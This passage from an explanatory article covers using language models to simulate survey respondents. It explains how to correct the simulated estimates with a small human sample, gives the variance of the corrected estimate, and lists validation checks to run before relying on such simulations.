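To test whether the model reasons from people's circumstances, Özkan changed a relevant detail in the prompt and, separately, an irrelevant one. The irrelevant change moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points for the relevant change. An accurate national distribution is therefore no evidence that the model's answers for particular groups are right.

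### Correcting the estimate with a small human sample

Instead of improving the model, researchers can measure its error and subtract it. They ask a small random sample of people the question, have the model predict each of these people's answers without seeing them, and add the average difference to the model's result for the population. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for profile $i$ in a large set of $N$ profiles, and $y_j$ is the real answer of person $j$ in a human sample of $n$, the estimate is

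$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

Say the model predicts an average of 0.70 over many profiles that represent the population. For 500 people it predicts 0.69, but they actually average 0.58. The model is 0.11 too high where researchers can check it, so the corrected estimate is

$$0.70 + (0.58 - 0.69) = 0.59$$

The result is 0.59 rather than 0.58 because the model predicts slightly more support in the whole population than among these 500 people. If that prediction has some basis, the correction uses it.

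The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the model is, provided that the large set and the human sample represent the same population, because the model's average error appears in both terms and cancels. But the correction does not guarantee that the estimate is precise.

A model that gives the same answer $m$ under every profile shows why. Its average is $m$ in the large set and $m$ among the 500 people, so

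$$\hat\theta = m + (\bar y - m) = \bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the human sample's own average. If the model had predicted 0.70 for everyone, the estimate would have been $0.70 + (0.58 - 0.70) = 0.58$. The bias is gone, but so is everything the model contributed. The standard error is that of 500 people, about 2.2 percentage points for a yes-or-no question, even with a million simulated respondents.

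To add precision, the model must predict which people answer differently from others. Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of people's answers and the model's predictions, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. When $N$ is very large, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f}{n}$$

The estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of $\sigma_y^2/n$, so the corrected estimate is less precise whenever $\sigma_f$ is greater than $2\rho\,\sigma_y$. If the predictions vary as much as people's answers, this happens when the correlation between them is below 0.5.

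Researchers can avoid this by giving the model a weight $\lambda$. With $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ as the model's averages for the large set and the human sample, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is $\rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which lowers the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2/n$. The table assumes that the model's predictions vary as much as people's answers, and shows how many people an ordinary survey would need to match the precision of 500 people plus the model.

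| Correlation with people's answers | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 521 |
| 0.4 | 417 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 625 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 1,389 |

At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, using the model with even the best weight is equivalent to surveying only about 21 more people. At 0.59, the best result in the German study, it would be equivalent to surveying more than 250 more, but the people in the large set must then have equally long histories. The correction suits a polling firm that already has such histories for thousands of panel members. The firm could ask 500 of them a new question and have a model predict the answers of the rest.

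Zhang and Ma tested a related correction that used answers from part of their human sample. It removed most of the difference between the human and simulated averages, but hardly changed the correlations on individual questions. Forcing the simulated answers to follow the human distribution made those correlations worse. A corrected average can therefore be right while the individual simulated answers are still poor.

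An informative model can considerably reduce the amount of human data needed. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by M. Wang and colleagues that reduced it by 25% to 80% by combining real and simulated choices between products with different features.

An overall correction does not fix the estimates for individual groups. If a model's errors for Democrats and Republicans cancel out, the average error is zero, so an overall correction leaves both errors in place. Each group needs its own correction, based on its own members' answers. In a sample of 500, a group that makes up an eighth of the population has about 62 people, which gives a standard error of about 6 points. The researcher also has to collect new human answers when opinion may have changed, because a correction based on last year's answers may no longer match the model's error.

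### Checks before relying on a silicon sample

A researcher should decide in advance which number the simulation has to estimate and how large an error would change the decision. The following checks then show whether it is accurate enough:

1. Ask real people some of the same questions, or very similar ones, and keep their answers out of the prompt and the training data. If the project is about a new subject, the test questions should be too. Held-back questions from a familiar survey will make the model look better than it is.

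2. Compare the simulation with cheap alternatives, such as the most common answer, the same model without a profile, the same model with demographics alone, and one request for the national percentages. The twins' accuracy of 75% looked much less impressive next to 73% with no profile.

3. Compare the error with the one a real survey would have. Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their human data to see how far such a sample typically falls from the full result. Their simulation came close to that standard on approval of President Trump, with an error of 2.1 points, but missed by 12.8 points on how many people had heard about recent events in Venezuela.

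4. Check every group that matters to the decision, both its average and the spread of answers within it. If the project concerns how opinions relate to one another, compare those correlations with the human ones as well.

5. Measure the correlation between simulated and real answers person by person. It determines how many human interviews the model can save after a correction.

6. Reword the prompt, change the order of the details and the answer options, and add a placebo detail. If these changes move the result as much as the difference the researcher wants to report, the simulation can't support that difference.

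7. Include questions whose human results appeared after the model's training ended, because a model can reproduce a published result from memory.

8. Record the exact model and settings, and repeat the checks when either changes. With demographic profiles, Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed the spread of answers considerably while the older GPT-4o hardly did, so a newer model can bring back a fault that an earlier check had ruled out.
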